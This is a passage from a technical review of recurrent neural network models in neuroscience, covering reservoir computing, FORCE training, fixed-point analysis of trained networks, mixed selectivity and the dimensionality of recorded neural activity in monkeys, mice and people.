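
### A comparison with monkey recordings

A reservoir can also serve as a clock if its activity follows the same path on every trial and never returns to an earlier state. In *Delay activity dynamics*, Cueva, Marcos and colleagues tested whether brains use this mechanism while an animal waits. They compared four sets of monkey recordings with three kinds of model: an attractor network, a random network with stabilised chaotic trajectories, and networks trained on the monkeys' tasks with backpropagation through time.

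Two measurements distinguish the models. The first is how accurately a classifier can infer elapsed time from the activity. The classifier should fail if the activity stays at a fixed point, but succeed in a reservoir even when the task doesn't require timing. The second is cumulative dimensionality, the number of linear dimensions the trajectory has covered so far. In the stabilised reservoir, this number grows steadily. If each neuron's rate instead ramps, meaning it rises or falls linearly with time, the trajectory stays in one dimension but still encodes time.

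For about 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, the classifier inferred time very accurately and the dimensionality rose quickly. The dimensionality then levelled off or grew only slowly in all four datasets. In a task with a 1.5-second delay before a possible reward, the classifier could no longer distinguish moments during this later period, even though the activity still indicated whether the monkey would be rewarded. In a task with delays of 3 or 6 seconds, it could distinguish moments more than about a second apart. The classifier was more precise in the two tasks that required the monkey to judge durations. Removing each neuron's linear trend reduced the timing information almost to chance in the recordings but not in the reservoir.

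Low dimensionality also lets the same readout work at different times. A classifier trained at one moment of the delay could identify the expected reward at other moments, but in the reservoir such a classifier performed at chance. The trained networks reproduced most of these findings. For the task with the longer delays, however, the network developed slow changes only after Cueva and colleagues added an output that predicted the next stimulus. Without that output, it stored the information at fixed points.

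The published version, *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding* (2020), concludes that the data rule out both constant activity and high-dimensional reservoirs as models of working memory. The data are strong evidence against the stabilised reservoir simulated in the paper. The paper acknowledges that very slow chaos could look low-dimensional during a short experiment, but such chaos would also have to explain the fast changes just after the stimulus. It would also need fine tuning, because by the mean-field formula, correlations that last 3 seconds in units with a 10-millisecond time constant require a coupling strength within about 0.006 of the transition.

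Cueva and colleagues did not test the early readout that Keup and colleagues propose. In Keup and colleagues' spiking network, the expansion took place within about 55 milliseconds, the average interval between a neuron's spikes. Cueva and colleagues set aside the first 500 milliseconds, when the stimulus probably still drives the activity, and counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins. A brain could use a brief high-dimensional response to process a stimulus and slower activity to store the result. In *Working Memory Requires a Combination of Transient and Attractor-Dominated Dynamics* (Nachstedt and Tetzlaff, 2017), a model network made few errors on unreliably timed inputs only when it combined transients for processing with attractors for storage.

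### What explains a reservoir's success

In a fixed-point explanation, parts of the trajectory correspond to parts of the computation. For example, a network stores a bit by moving from one attractor to another. Jaeger's sine-wave reservoir approximates its target with a weighted sum of 100 responses, and nothing in the reservoir corresponds to the steps of raising a number to the seventh power. Redrawing the reservoir's random weights would produce different responses that might work equally well.

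We know the output weights exactly, but they don't divide the computation into a separate part for each unit, because regression fits all the weights together. In the earlier example with weights of 1,000 and −1,000, the two units carry almost the same signal, and only the difference between them affects the output.

The explanation therefore has to come from the whole set of responses. In *Fundamental performance bounds on time-series generation using reservoir computing*, Qian and Fiete (2024) quantify this for reservoirs that receive their own output as feedback. They estimate the error as 1/(Np), where p is the fraction of independent directions in which the activity varies enough for the readout to use. Neither N nor p refers to a particular unit or moment.

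Such an explanation should predict which targets are out of reach, not just restate that the regression worked. Jaeger's reservoir has no constant input, and tanh is an odd function, so reversing the sign of the input history reverses the sign of every unit's activity. A sine wave reverses sign when shifted by half a period, so every unit's response to it does too, as does any weighted sum of those responses. The function sin⁷ also reverses sign under this shift, but sin² stays the same, so no linear readout of this reservoir can produce sin², however many units the reservoir has. One can predict this failure without finding a fixed point or following a trajectory. Giving the units a constant input removes the obstacle.

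## FORCE learning and what is found inside the trained networks

A reservoir can generate a signal without external input if its own output returns to it as feedback. Training such a network is harder than fitting a readout to recorded activity, because changing the output weights changes the feedback, and therefore the activity the weights have to fit. In 2004 Jaeger and Haas avoided this problem by feeding the network the target signal during training and connecting its own output only afterwards. They also started with networks that were silent without input. *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks* (Sussillo and Abbott, 2009) introduced FORCE ("first-order reduced and controlled error"), which instead trains a chaotic network while its own output keeps feeding back into it.

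In the basic version of FORCE learning, the random weights inside the network never change. The trained network performs a task but still contains the full random matrix that made it chaotic, so it is a good test of whether fixed points can explain such networks.

### The algorithm

Sussillo and Abbott's standard network has 1,000 units with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a coupling strength of 1.5, and connections between a random tenth of the pairs of units. With time measured in time constants, it follows

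dx/dt = −x + Jr + uz, with r = tanh(x) and z = wᵀr

Here z is the output, w is the list of output weights, and u is a list of fixed random feedback weights between −1 and 1. Training changes only w. The algorithm also keeps an N-by-N matrix P, which starts as the identity matrix divided by a constant α. At short intervals, it repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the error with the old weights, e = wᵀr − f, where f is the current value of the target.
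2. Replace P with P − (P r rᵀ P)/(1 + rᵀPr).
3. Replace w with w − ePr, using the new P.
4. Send the new output back through u and run the network until the next update.

This update rule is called recursive least squares. After each update, P equals (Σrrᵀ + αI)⁻¹, where the sum runs over all updates so far. The same inverse appears in ridge regression, with α as the penalty, so each update refits the readout to the whole history of activity.

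If the output weights start at zero, the first error is −f. The first update reduces it to

−αf / (α + rᵀr)

Suppose the mean squared rate is 0.3, so that rᵀr is 300 for 1,000 units. The remaining error is then about 0.3% of the target with α = 1 and 25% with α = 100. Sussillo and Abbott found values of α from 1 to 100 effective, depending on the task. A very small α can make the weights change so fast that the algorithm becomes unstable, and a very large one can let the output drift from the target.

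Each later update multiplies the error by 1 − rᵀPr. This factor starts near zero and approaches 1 as P shrinks, so the corrections become smaller. The error before each update also stays small, because the network's state has had little time to change since the last one. Ordinary training slowly reduces a large initial error, whereas FORCE keeps the error small from the first update, with smaller and smaller weight changes needed to do so. Training usually takes about 1,000 time constants, or 10 seconds of simulated time.

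Keeping the error small makes the feedback close enough to the target to suppress the chaos, as a strong external input would. The small errors that remain expose instabilities, which the algorithm can then correct. To test whether these errors help, Sussillo and Abbott trained networks on feedback that mixed the target with the network's real output. Most runs produced a stable network only when the target made up less than 15% of the feedback. When the feedback was the target alone, as in Jaeger and Haas's method, the output typically matched the target for a short time after training and then drifted away from it. Adding noise to the feedback raised that method's success rate to about half, but with larger errors than FORCE.

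The matrix P also sets a separate learning rate for each direction of activity. For a principal component with variance λ, the rate after M updates is 1/(Mλ + α). The weights on high-variance components therefore settle early, while those on low-variance components continue to change quickly and keep the output on target.

For a target made of four sine waves, eight principal components of the trained network's activity were enough to reconstruct the output accurately. Yet across five runs from different starting weights, training set the weights on about 50 components to the same values each time. The extra components contribute little to the output but may help keep the network stable. An explanation based on only eight components would therefore show how the network produces the wave, but could miss what keeps the wave going.

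### What the feedback does to the weights

Substituting z = wᵀr into the network's equation gives

dx/dt = −x + (J + uwᵀ)r

*full-FORCE* points out that the feedback is therefore equivalent to changing the recurrent weights from J to J + uwᵀ. The matrix uwᵀ has rank one because its contribution points along u whatever the activity is. With three outputs, the change has rank three.

*Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training* stresses that the trained weight matrix always remains high-rank, although strong feedback can give it a few dominant eigenvalues. The argument that low-rank weights confine activity to a few dimensions therefore doesn't apply. Sussillo and Abbott observe that the weights inside the basic network are completely random even after training, so studying them would reveal very little about how the network performs its task.

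They also applied FORCE to the internal weights, treating every unit as if it were the output. Training can then change many more weights, but the signal it adds is still simple. In a network of 750 units, the input that training added to each neuron was nearly identical to the target.

### Whether initial chaos helps

Sussillo and Abbott trained networks with coupling strengths g from 0.75 to 1.56 on the four-sine target. As g rose, training needed fewer cycles of the target and the final error fell. The output weights also became smaller, which makes the readout less sensitive to noise. Training failed below 0.75, where the network is silent without feedback, and above 1.56, where the feedback could no longer suppress the chaos. Sussillo and Abbott call the best value the "edge of chaos", by which they mean the largest g at which FORCE still works, well above the transition at g = 1.

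The upper limit on g depends on the target. When the target was a sine wave of very low amplitude, a network with g = 1.5 stayed chaotic during training and failed to learn. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* also found that networks of 2,000 neurons, trained over a grid of 1,600 combinations of reservoir and feedback strength, could not learn once the reservoir strength was large enough.

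These results do not carry over to every kind of unit. Nicola (2025), in *The Coupling Strength Is a Scale Parameter in Threshold Power-Law Reservoirs*, considers units whose rate is zero for negative activation and xᵏ for positive activation. Take k = 1/2 and define new variables y = x/g². Then

dx/dt = −x + gωf(x) becomes dy/dt = −y + ωf(y)

where ω holds the random weights before scaling. The coupling strength has vanished. Doubling g quadruples every activation and doubles every rate, but the trajectories keep their shape and timing. A network of this kind that is chaotic at one positive g is chaotic at all of them, so there is no transition for a researcher to tune towards. The same holds for every positive power except k = 1, the rectified linear unit.

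So if output and feedback weights solve a task at one coupling strength g, rescaled weights solve it equally well at any other. For k = 1/2, doubling g requires halving the output weights and quadrupling the feedback weights. Nicola confirmed this on a network trained to reproduce the Rössler system, a chaotic system with three variables. But the theorem only guarantees that the weights exist. FORCE keeps the feedback weights fixed, so it may never find them if g is badly chosen.

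A tanh network lacks this freedom because its rates saturate at a fixed size. Sussillo and Abbott's finding is therefore about networks with saturating units, and it comes from one target. Nicola's theorem doesn't contradict their claim that chaos helps, since changing the coupling strength g in his networks doesn't change how chaotic they are. But it does show that coupling strength is not a general measure of how suitable a reservoir is for training.

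### Inside a three-bit memory

The most complete fixed-point analysis of a FORCE-trained network is Sussillo and Barak's study of a three-bit flip-flop. The network has 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally pulses to +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore pulses on the other two. The network therefore has to store 2³ = 8 memories.

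Minimising the network's squared speed, starting from 600 states along its trajectories, produced 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Two have four unstable directions, and the remaining 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Trajectories that start just to either side of one of these 16 saddles run to the two memories it separates.

To test whether the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of the pulse that switches the memory from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As they raised it from zero, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back. Once the pulse was strong enough, the state passed the saddle and settled at the new memory. This is stronger evidence than the saddle's location on a plot, because the saddle predicts how the network responds to pulses it doesn't normally receive.

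Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs. Sussillo and Barak note that two memories can have more than one saddle between them, unlike in hand-designed memory networks. Trajectories leaving the two points with four unstable directions appear to connect three memories, but Sussillo and Barak found no obvious use for these points.

The list of 26 must also be incomplete. Without input, this network is symmetric between positive and negative activity, like Jaeger's reservoir, so if x is a fixed point, −x is one too. The silent state is the only fixed point that is its own mirror image, so a complete finite list has an odd number of entries. The missing point may well be the silent state. There is no reason to expect the network to approach that state when a single bit switches, so its absence from the list barely weakens the explanation.

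Fixed points explain how this network holds a memory and why a weak pulse fails to change it. They explain less about what happens during a switch from one memory to another. Sussillo and Barak calculated the points with the inputs turned off, and a pulse moves the state partly along directions outside the three principal components that separate the memories. Explaining why a pulse on one input does not change the other two bits requires following the state while the input is on.

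### Inside the sine-wave generator

Sussillo and Barak trained all the weights of their sine-wave network with a different method, Hessian-free optimisation, which uses gradients and takes the curvature of the error into account. The 51 target frequencies were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time.

The unstable fixed point inside each loop predicts the frequency of the wave. For the four slowest waves, the search also found a fixed point outside the loop, which Sussillo and Barak left out of their account. Along all 51 loops, the linear term of the expansion around the inner fixed point was at least twice as large as the quadratic term, so the linear description is reasonable even though the state stays far from that point.

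The input sets the sine generator's frequency by moving the fixed point and changing its eigenvalues, but this does not explain the constant amplitude. Fixed points therefore explain the flip-flop's stored states, but only the speed of motion around the sine generator's attractor.

### Why a random network acquires simple structure

In *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rivkind and Barak (2015) explain how a network with thousands of random weights can end up with a simple arrangement of fixed points. They study networks trained to hold their output at one or more constant values. They cut the feedback loop and send a constant signal A through the feedback weights instead. If A is strong enough to suppress the chaos, the network settles at the same state wherever it starts. Changing A moves this state along a curve.

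Once the loop is reconnected, a fixed point of the whole network has to lie on this curve, at a point where the network's output equals the A it receives. Finding such points is a problem in one variable, no matter how many units there are. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, point out that the curve depends on the random weights and the feedback weights but not on the output weights, so training can only change where the fixed points lie along it. They could reconstruct the curve well in three linear dimensions, though less accurately as g increased.

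By the same reasoning, the flip-flop's three outputs should place its memories on a three-dimensional surface, which is consistent with a plot of three principal components in which all eight memories are clearly separated. This reasoning does not hold where the feedback is too weak to suppress chaos. For g above 1, the curve has a gap around A = 0, and the random weights alone have exponentially many unstable fixed points. A trained network could still have many fixed points in that region, and a search along task trajectories would be unlikely to find them.

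Rivkind and Barak also calculated whether the trained fixed points are stable. When the loop closes, most eigenvalues remain in the disk that the random weights produce, and a single target adds just one eigenvalue that matters to the output. In the limit of large N it is

λ = −⟨φ(x)[φ(x) − xφ′(x)]⟩ / ⟨φ(x)²⟩

where the averages run over units at the fixed point. For tanh, the bracket has the same sign as φ(x), so λ is negative and the output is stable. For rectified linear units with a positive threshold θ, the bracket equals −θ in every active unit, so λ is positive and the output runs away from its target. Saturation makes the difference. If the feedback rises slightly, the output of a tanh network rises by a smaller proportion, which brings the feedback back down. Above a threshold, the output rises by a larger proportion and pushes the feedback further up.

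When a network is trained on M targets, M eigenvalues govern its output near each fixed point. These eigenvalues can be complex, so the output can oscillate. A network with g = 1, trained to produce outputs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, had growing oscillations around 0.5. At g = 0.9, the fixed point at 0.5 was stable and responded most strongly to inputs of a particular frequency, while the point at 1.5 had no preferred frequency. These calculations assume ordinary least-squares weights. Rivkind and Barak suggest that FORCE can stabilise some targets that are unstable with those weights.

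In their theory, as a tanh network approaches the edge of chaos, disturbances of its internal activity take longer and longer to die out, but the output's recovery time remains finite. The output can therefore be reliable while most of the network's activity fluctuates.

### How training uses the random weights

In the networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic analysed in 2018, the low-rank part of the connectivity is independent of the random part. The random weights then produce their usual disk of eigenvalues, and an added matrix mnᵀ contributes at most one eigenvalue outside it, equal to nᵀm. Training breaks this independence because it fits the output weights to activity that the random weights helped to produce.

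Schuessler and colleagues calculated what the correlation adds. An eigenvalue λ outside the disk satisfies

λ = θ₀ + θ₁/λ + θ₂/λ² + …, with θₖ = nᵀJᵏm

Here θₖ measures how much of a signal sent out along m returns to n after passing through the random weights k times. If n is independent of J, only θ₀ remains. If θ₁ is also non-zero, there are two outlying eigenvalues. For example, θ₀ = 2.4 and θ₁ = −1.69 give 1.2 ± 0.5i. Subtracting 1 for the leak leaves 0.2 ± 0.5i, so the state grows at a rate of 0.2 and rotates at 0.5 radians per time constant. A real rank-one matrix has no complex eigenvalues, so it could not rotate the state by itself. A FORCE network with one output can oscillate because its feedback signal also passes through the random weights.

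Schuessler and colleagues found that the size of the smallest suitable rank-one matrix grows exponentially with the number of outlier eigenvalues. If each outlier has a magnitude of about 2 and g is 0.8, every new one multiplies that size by 2.5. By this formula, only four outliers are needed in a network of 1,000 units before the added matrix is larger than the random one, by the usual sum-of-squares measure. A single output is therefore a poor way to give a network many independent patterns.

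Stronger random weights reduce the size of the matrix that must be added to produce an outlier eigenvalue. For a single outlier λ and random weights of strength g, that size is √(λ² − g²), so an eigenvalue of 1.5 needs a matrix of size 1.27 at g = 0.8 but only 0.54 at g = 1.4. This may be one reason Sussillo and Abbott's output weights shrank as g increased, although the formula applies near the silent state and their networks operated far from it.

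*Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) describes how chaos disappears during training. The target is constant, and each output weight changes slowly, in proportion to the error and the unit's rate. In the particle picture of mean-field theory, the growing feedback adds a constant force that makes the valley shallower and narrower. At a critical output, where g²⟨φ′(x)²⟩ = 1, the valley disappears and the fast fluctuations stop. Rivkind and Barak's network, with its loop cut, stops having a stable state at the same limit.

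For g = 1.3, the critical output is 0.2 times the target. Vaidya's equations imply that the feedback at that point provides less than a tenth of the variance of a typical unit's input, so the network needs to learn only a small part of its task before the chaos stops. The learning rate affects how long the network takes to reach the critical output, but not the value of that output.

In 33 simulations with 5,000 units, the average course of learning agreed well with the theory, but only after Vaidya aligned the runs at the time each reached an output of 0.8. The delay before learning accelerated varied between runs, and the theory doesn't predict it. The learning rule is also much slower than FORCE, which makes nearly the whole correction in its first update. Vaidya's theory therefore describes how feedback can remove chaos in general, rather than how FORCE training proceeds.

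### Trajectories that neither stop nor repeat

A trained network can also produce a sequence that runs once and then stops. Sussillo and Abbott did this by giving a network two outputs. Feedback from one creates a fixed point, which brings the chaotic network to the same state before each performance. Feedback from the other then drives the sequence, after which the network becomes chaotic again. The fixed point explains why the sequence starts reliably, but not what the network does afterward. Sussillo and Abbott used the same method in a larger network that reproduced 95 joint angles of a person running or walking.

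Laje and Buonomano (2013) stabilised a stretch of the network's own chaotic activity, using a method called innate training. They started the untrained network with a brief input, recorded the activity of every unit for a period, and used this recording as the target. They then restarted the network from different states and used recursive least squares to adjust the recurrent weights until the units followed the recorded path again. Because the network had already produced this path before training, its weights only needed to be adjusted to make the path repeatable.

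After training, a disturbed trajectory returns to the path and continues along it, so a readout can use the activity to time an action or draw a complicated shape. After the trained period ends, the activity can become chaotic again. The path contains no fixed point, since a state that reached one would stay there. Because the trajectory is moving and is stable only for a limited time, its stability has to be measured by how quickly disturbances grow or shrink along the path. These growth rates show that the network returns to the path, but they don't explain the path's shape. The shape comes from the original random weights, and there is no simpler account of why the path takes one turn rather than another.

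This also limits what can be concluded from Cueva and colleagues' comparison with monkey recordings. Their stabilised reservoir keeps entering new dimensions because it is trained to reproduce a piece of chaotic activity, whereas a FORCE network trained to produce a slow ramp need not. Evidence against that reservoir as a model of working memory therefore does not count against every network that begins in a chaotic state.

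*full-FORCE* also gives every unit its own target but derives the targets from the task. A second random network receives the desired output as an input. Training adjusts the recurrent weights of the task network until each unit receives the same total input as its counterpart in the second network. The change to the weights no longer has to be rank one or tied to the output weights. The motivation was partly practical. Some studies had found that FORCE networks needed many more units than gradient-trained networks on problems such as speech recognition. The activity of FORCE networks could also be more complicated than that of recorded neurons.

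Engelken and colleagues compared full-FORCE with other methods on a task that required an oscillation of changing frequency. One fixed point with one pair of unstable directions has only one frequency of rotation, so it could not explain the whole response the way it explained each wave of the sine generator.

In some trained networks, even the path is unreliable. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* includes a network that starts close to chaos and learns to report whether two cues, separated by a delay, were the same. After training, small disturbances still make nearby trajectories diverge, but the final answer is correct. A fixed-point search might find states associated with the two answers, but it would not show why the earlier divergence is harmless. That depends on how the diverging directions relate to the readout and to the boundary between the answers.

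### Three models of one memory task

Researchers have compared ordered, random and trained networks on a task that monkeys perform. A monkey feels a vibration, remembers its frequency during a delay, feels a second vibration and reports which had the higher frequency. Machens, Romo and Brody, in *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition*, designed a small network of mutually inhibiting neurons that loads the first frequency, holds it through the delay and compares it with the second. This shows that an orderly circuit can solve the task, but not that the monkey's brain contains one.

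*From Fixed Points to Chaos* (Barak, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) compared three models with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. The first stores the frequency as a position on a line attractor. The second is a random chaotic network in which only the readout learns the task. The third starts out random, and training then adjusts both its recurrent connections and its readout.

In the recordings, some neurons kept a steady preference for high or low frequencies throughout the delay. Most had a more complicated relationship to the stimulus, which changed considerably over time. A line attractor explains the steady neurons but not the changing majority, because its state stays where the first vibration put it. The random network performed the task surprisingly well and matched some features of the recordings without storing the frequency at any fixed point. The partly trained network described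 the data better than the random one, though none of the three models reproduced every feature.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a prefrontal network might start out random with respect to a task and at first rely on changes in its readout. More training would then produce more neurons with steady preferences. One could test this by recording from the same animals as they learn, but recordings from trained animals alone cannot show the change.

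The task doesn't require a line of fixed points either. *Timing over Tuning* proposes a model in which the stored activity drifts during the delay. The exact frequency is lost, but higher frequencies still leave higher activity. If the drift is similar on every trial, a readout adjusted to the length of the delay could still make the comparison. Good performance on this task is therefore weak evidence for a line attractor. In such a model, an analysis of fixed points would find the states that the activity drifts toward, not the ones that hold the memory during the delay.

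## Mixed selectivity and high-dimensional population codes

Many prefrontal neurons in the vibration task responded to the stimulus in complicated, changing ways that are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. These responses may still be useful to a neuron that receives input from the whole population. If so, describing the population by a few directions in state space could leave out what makes the computation possible.

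Suppose a task has two variables, a and b. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of them, as in a firing rate of 5 + 10a. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity adds the separate effects of a and b, as in 5 + 10a + 4b. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the other, as in 5 + 10ab.

### Exclusive-or and Cover's count

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let two pure neurons fire at rates equal to a and b. The four possible conditions are the corners of a square. A readout neuron fires if w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold θ. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the corners "fire" or "stay silent", and suitable weights exist for 14 of them.

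The two exceptions are exclusive-or, where the readout should fire only when exactly one variable is 1, and its opposite. For exclusive-or, the readout must fire at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, which gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. It must stay silent at (0, 0), so θ ≥ 0, and at (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights satisfy all of these conditions, because 2θ ≥ θ when θ ≥ 0. The opposite function fails too, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other.

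Adding a neuron whose firing rate is ab moves the corner (1, 1) out of the plane of the other three, so the readout can produce all 16 labellings. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −2 give the readout an input of 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, and a threshold of 1/2 then produces exclusive-or. A neuron that fires at a + b wouldn't help, because the readout can already form that sum. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe the same solution for a task in which an animal must recognise which pictures belong together. The added neuron distinguishes the second pictures only if a particular picture came first.

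Cover worked out the general count in 1965. If P points lie in N dimensions without special alignments, such as three points on a line, the number of labellings available to a linear readout with a threshold is

C(P, N) = 2 Σₖ (P − 1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to N

A linear readout can produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 two-way labellings of four points in general position in two dimensions, and all 16 in three dimensions. In general, producing all 2ᴾ labellings of P points requires P − 1 dimensions. For 24 points, seven dimensions allow fewer than 5% of the 16.8 million labellings, 11 allow half, and 23 allow all of them. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) therefore argue that high-dimensional representations with mixed selectivity let a simple readout produce a huge number of different responses, which highly specialised neurons would prevent. Random nonlinear connections can create this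 mixed selectivity, as they do in a reservoir network.

### Dimension in the monkey prefrontal cortex

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a sequence of two different objects from a set of four and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in others it looked at the remembered objects in the order they had appeared. There were 24 conditions, from four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two task types.

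Rigotti and colleagues tested whether nonlinear mixed selectivity carries information by adding noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both task types. A decoder could still infer the task type from the population's activity because responses to particular combinations of task and objects still differed.

They measured dimension by estimating how many of the 2²⁴ two-way labellings of the 24 conditions a linear classifier could reproduce on held-out trials, then taking the base-2 logarithm. To estimate it for populations larger than the recorded one, they created artificial neurons by relabelling the objects in recorded responses. The estimate levelled off near its maximum of 24, while simulated neurons with pure selectivity gave less than 8. The score can be much higher than the number of axes the responses span. By Cover's formula, 24 points in 11 dimensions could score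 23, since a linear classifier could produce half of all labellings. A high score means that a linear readout could perform a great many two-way classifications of these conditions.

Across the 12 conditions of the recall task, the dimension of the activity of 121 neurons was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects equally well in either case, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The difference in dimension remained after subtracting the linear part of each neuron's selectivity but disappeared after subtracting the nonlinear part. But a lapse of attention could have both weakened the nonlinear mixtures and caused the errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that the weaker mixtures caused them.

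Results from mice are divided, so a fall in dimension is not a general sign of error. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice performed a navigation task in which the rewarded direction was the exclusive-or of two cues. Each cell in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less exclusive-or information on error trials than on correct ones. In *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, however, the dimension of the population activity barely changed when expert mice made errors, even though the activity distinguished the task variables less well.

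### The cost in generalisation

A high-dimensional code makes many labellings possible, but what a readout learns in some conditions may not carry over to others. For example, let c and v, each +1 or −1, stand for the context and the value of a reward, and represent each condition by the point (c, v, εcv), where ε sets the strength of the mixed response.

A decoder trained to identify the context from only the two conditions with v = +1 does best with the direction (1, 0, ε). Its output is c(1 + ε²) on the training conditions and c(1 − ε²) on the untrained conditions, where v = −1. With ε = 0, the points form a flat square, and the decoder works perfectly in the new conditions, but exclusive-or cannot be decoded. With ε = 1, the four points are equally far apart, so exclusive-or is as easy to read as context, but the output in the new conditions is zero and the decoder performs at chance.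 With an intermediate value of ε = 0.5, the output in the new conditions is 60% as large as in training, and the third axis still separates the exclusive-or pairs.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found a compromise of this kind in monkeys. The monkeys had to either release or hold a button, depending on which of four images they saw, and a correct response earned a reward for only two of the images. These rules switched without warning between two contexts every 50 to 70 trials, so the four images and two contexts made eight conditions. The "shattering dimensionality" is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two groups of four. For their cross-condition test, they instead trained each decoder on some conditions and tested it on the rest.

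Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Shortly before an image appeared, the shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75, where chance is 0.5. In all three areas, decoders for the context and for the previous trial's reward value also worked in conditions they had not been trained on. The team compared the recordings with a model that places the eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-variable version of the flat square. When they tuned the box to match the generalisation scores, its shattering dimensionality was always lower than that of the recordings, so the neurons' responses resembled a distorted box.

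The compromise did not always hold. Just after an image appeared, a decoder trained on every condition identified the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but decoders tested on conditions left out of their training performed at chance.

On error trials, generalisation for context fell in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, but this contrast is weaker than it sounds. The estimated falls in ordinary decoding were 0.05 to 0.07. In the prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the falls in generalisation, but about three times as uncertain.

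Learning can change how well a code generalises. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares how neurons distinguished two contexts in two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, neurons' selectivity for context in one set was not significantly correlated with their selectivity for it in the other (−0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other. Mixed selectivity and generalisation can also occur together in people. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people playing a chase game and found neurons with mixed responses to gaze direction and the positions of the player, prey and predator.

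### How high-dimensional real activity is

Experiments with 8 or 24 conditions cannot reveal hundreds of dimensions. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed natural images to awake mice and recorded about 10,000 neurons. The variance of the nth principal component of the responses was proportional to 1/n. If 10,000 components followed this rule exactly, the participation ratio would be about 58. The first 75 components would account for half the variance, but about 3,800 would be needed to account for 90%. The same activity can therefore count as low- or high-dimensional, depending on the measure.

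Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the variance decayed much more slowly, the code would be rough, meaning that tiny changes to an image would dominate the response. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* finds a similar decay in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. In human brain scans, *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) reports power-law decay across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. Many of these dimensions are shared between people, which would be unlikely if the weaker ones were only noise. But according to *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, such spectra are difficult to estimate from noisy data, especially with more neurons than trials.

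Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex during spontaneous behaviour. They used shared variance component analysis, which finds activity patterns in one group of neurons that vary with patterns in another and tests them on held-out data. They repeated this for samples of different sizes, using their code *scaling_analysis*, and found that the number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half the variance, while the rest had no immediate connection to what the mouse was doing.

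Others find a limit. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* re-examines published recordings from mouse visual and dorsal cortex and finds that the reliable dimension levels off in large samples. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reach a similar conclusion for the participation ratio, which they write as

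D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here v is the spread of the neurons' variances, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. If v = 1, m = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the participation ratio is 58 for 275 neurons and 97 for 10,000, and it cannot exceed 99 however many neurons are included. Dahmen and colleagues analysed over 8,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex, with at most 520 per session, and estimated that the ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons. Imaging of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex supported their extrapolation.

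The participation ratio can level off while the number of reliable dimensions continues to grow, because weak dimensions hardly affect it. Under the 1/n rule, going from 10,000 components to a million raises the ratio only from 58 to 126. The result of Dahmen and colleagues is therefore compatible with that of Manley and colleagues. The re-examination of shared variance is harder to reconcile with the result of Manley and colleagues, since it applies the same method and finds a limit.

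A low measured dimension may also reflect the experiment. Gao and colleagues argued in 2017 that a simple task limits the dimension that any recording can reveal, however many neurons it includes. Activity that changes smoothly needs time to produce a new, independent pattern. If a reach lasts one second and activity stays correlated for about 100 milliseconds, the reach can produce only about ten such patterns. Reaching in more directions would allow more. *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing* finds that higher-dimensional stimuli double the proportion of neurons with mixed responses in a network model, so a simple task could also hide mixed selectivity.

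In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) added a limited recording time and constant external inputs to the 1988 random network. The dimension of its activity then matched that of recordings from the primate motor cortex. But over such short recordings, the predicted dimension hardly depends on the network's parameters, so the match cannot show that the cortex has random wiring. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the directions in which activity fluctuates under different behavioural conditions, because these can be more sensitive to the wiring than dimension is.

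### High-dimensional activity from low-rank wiring

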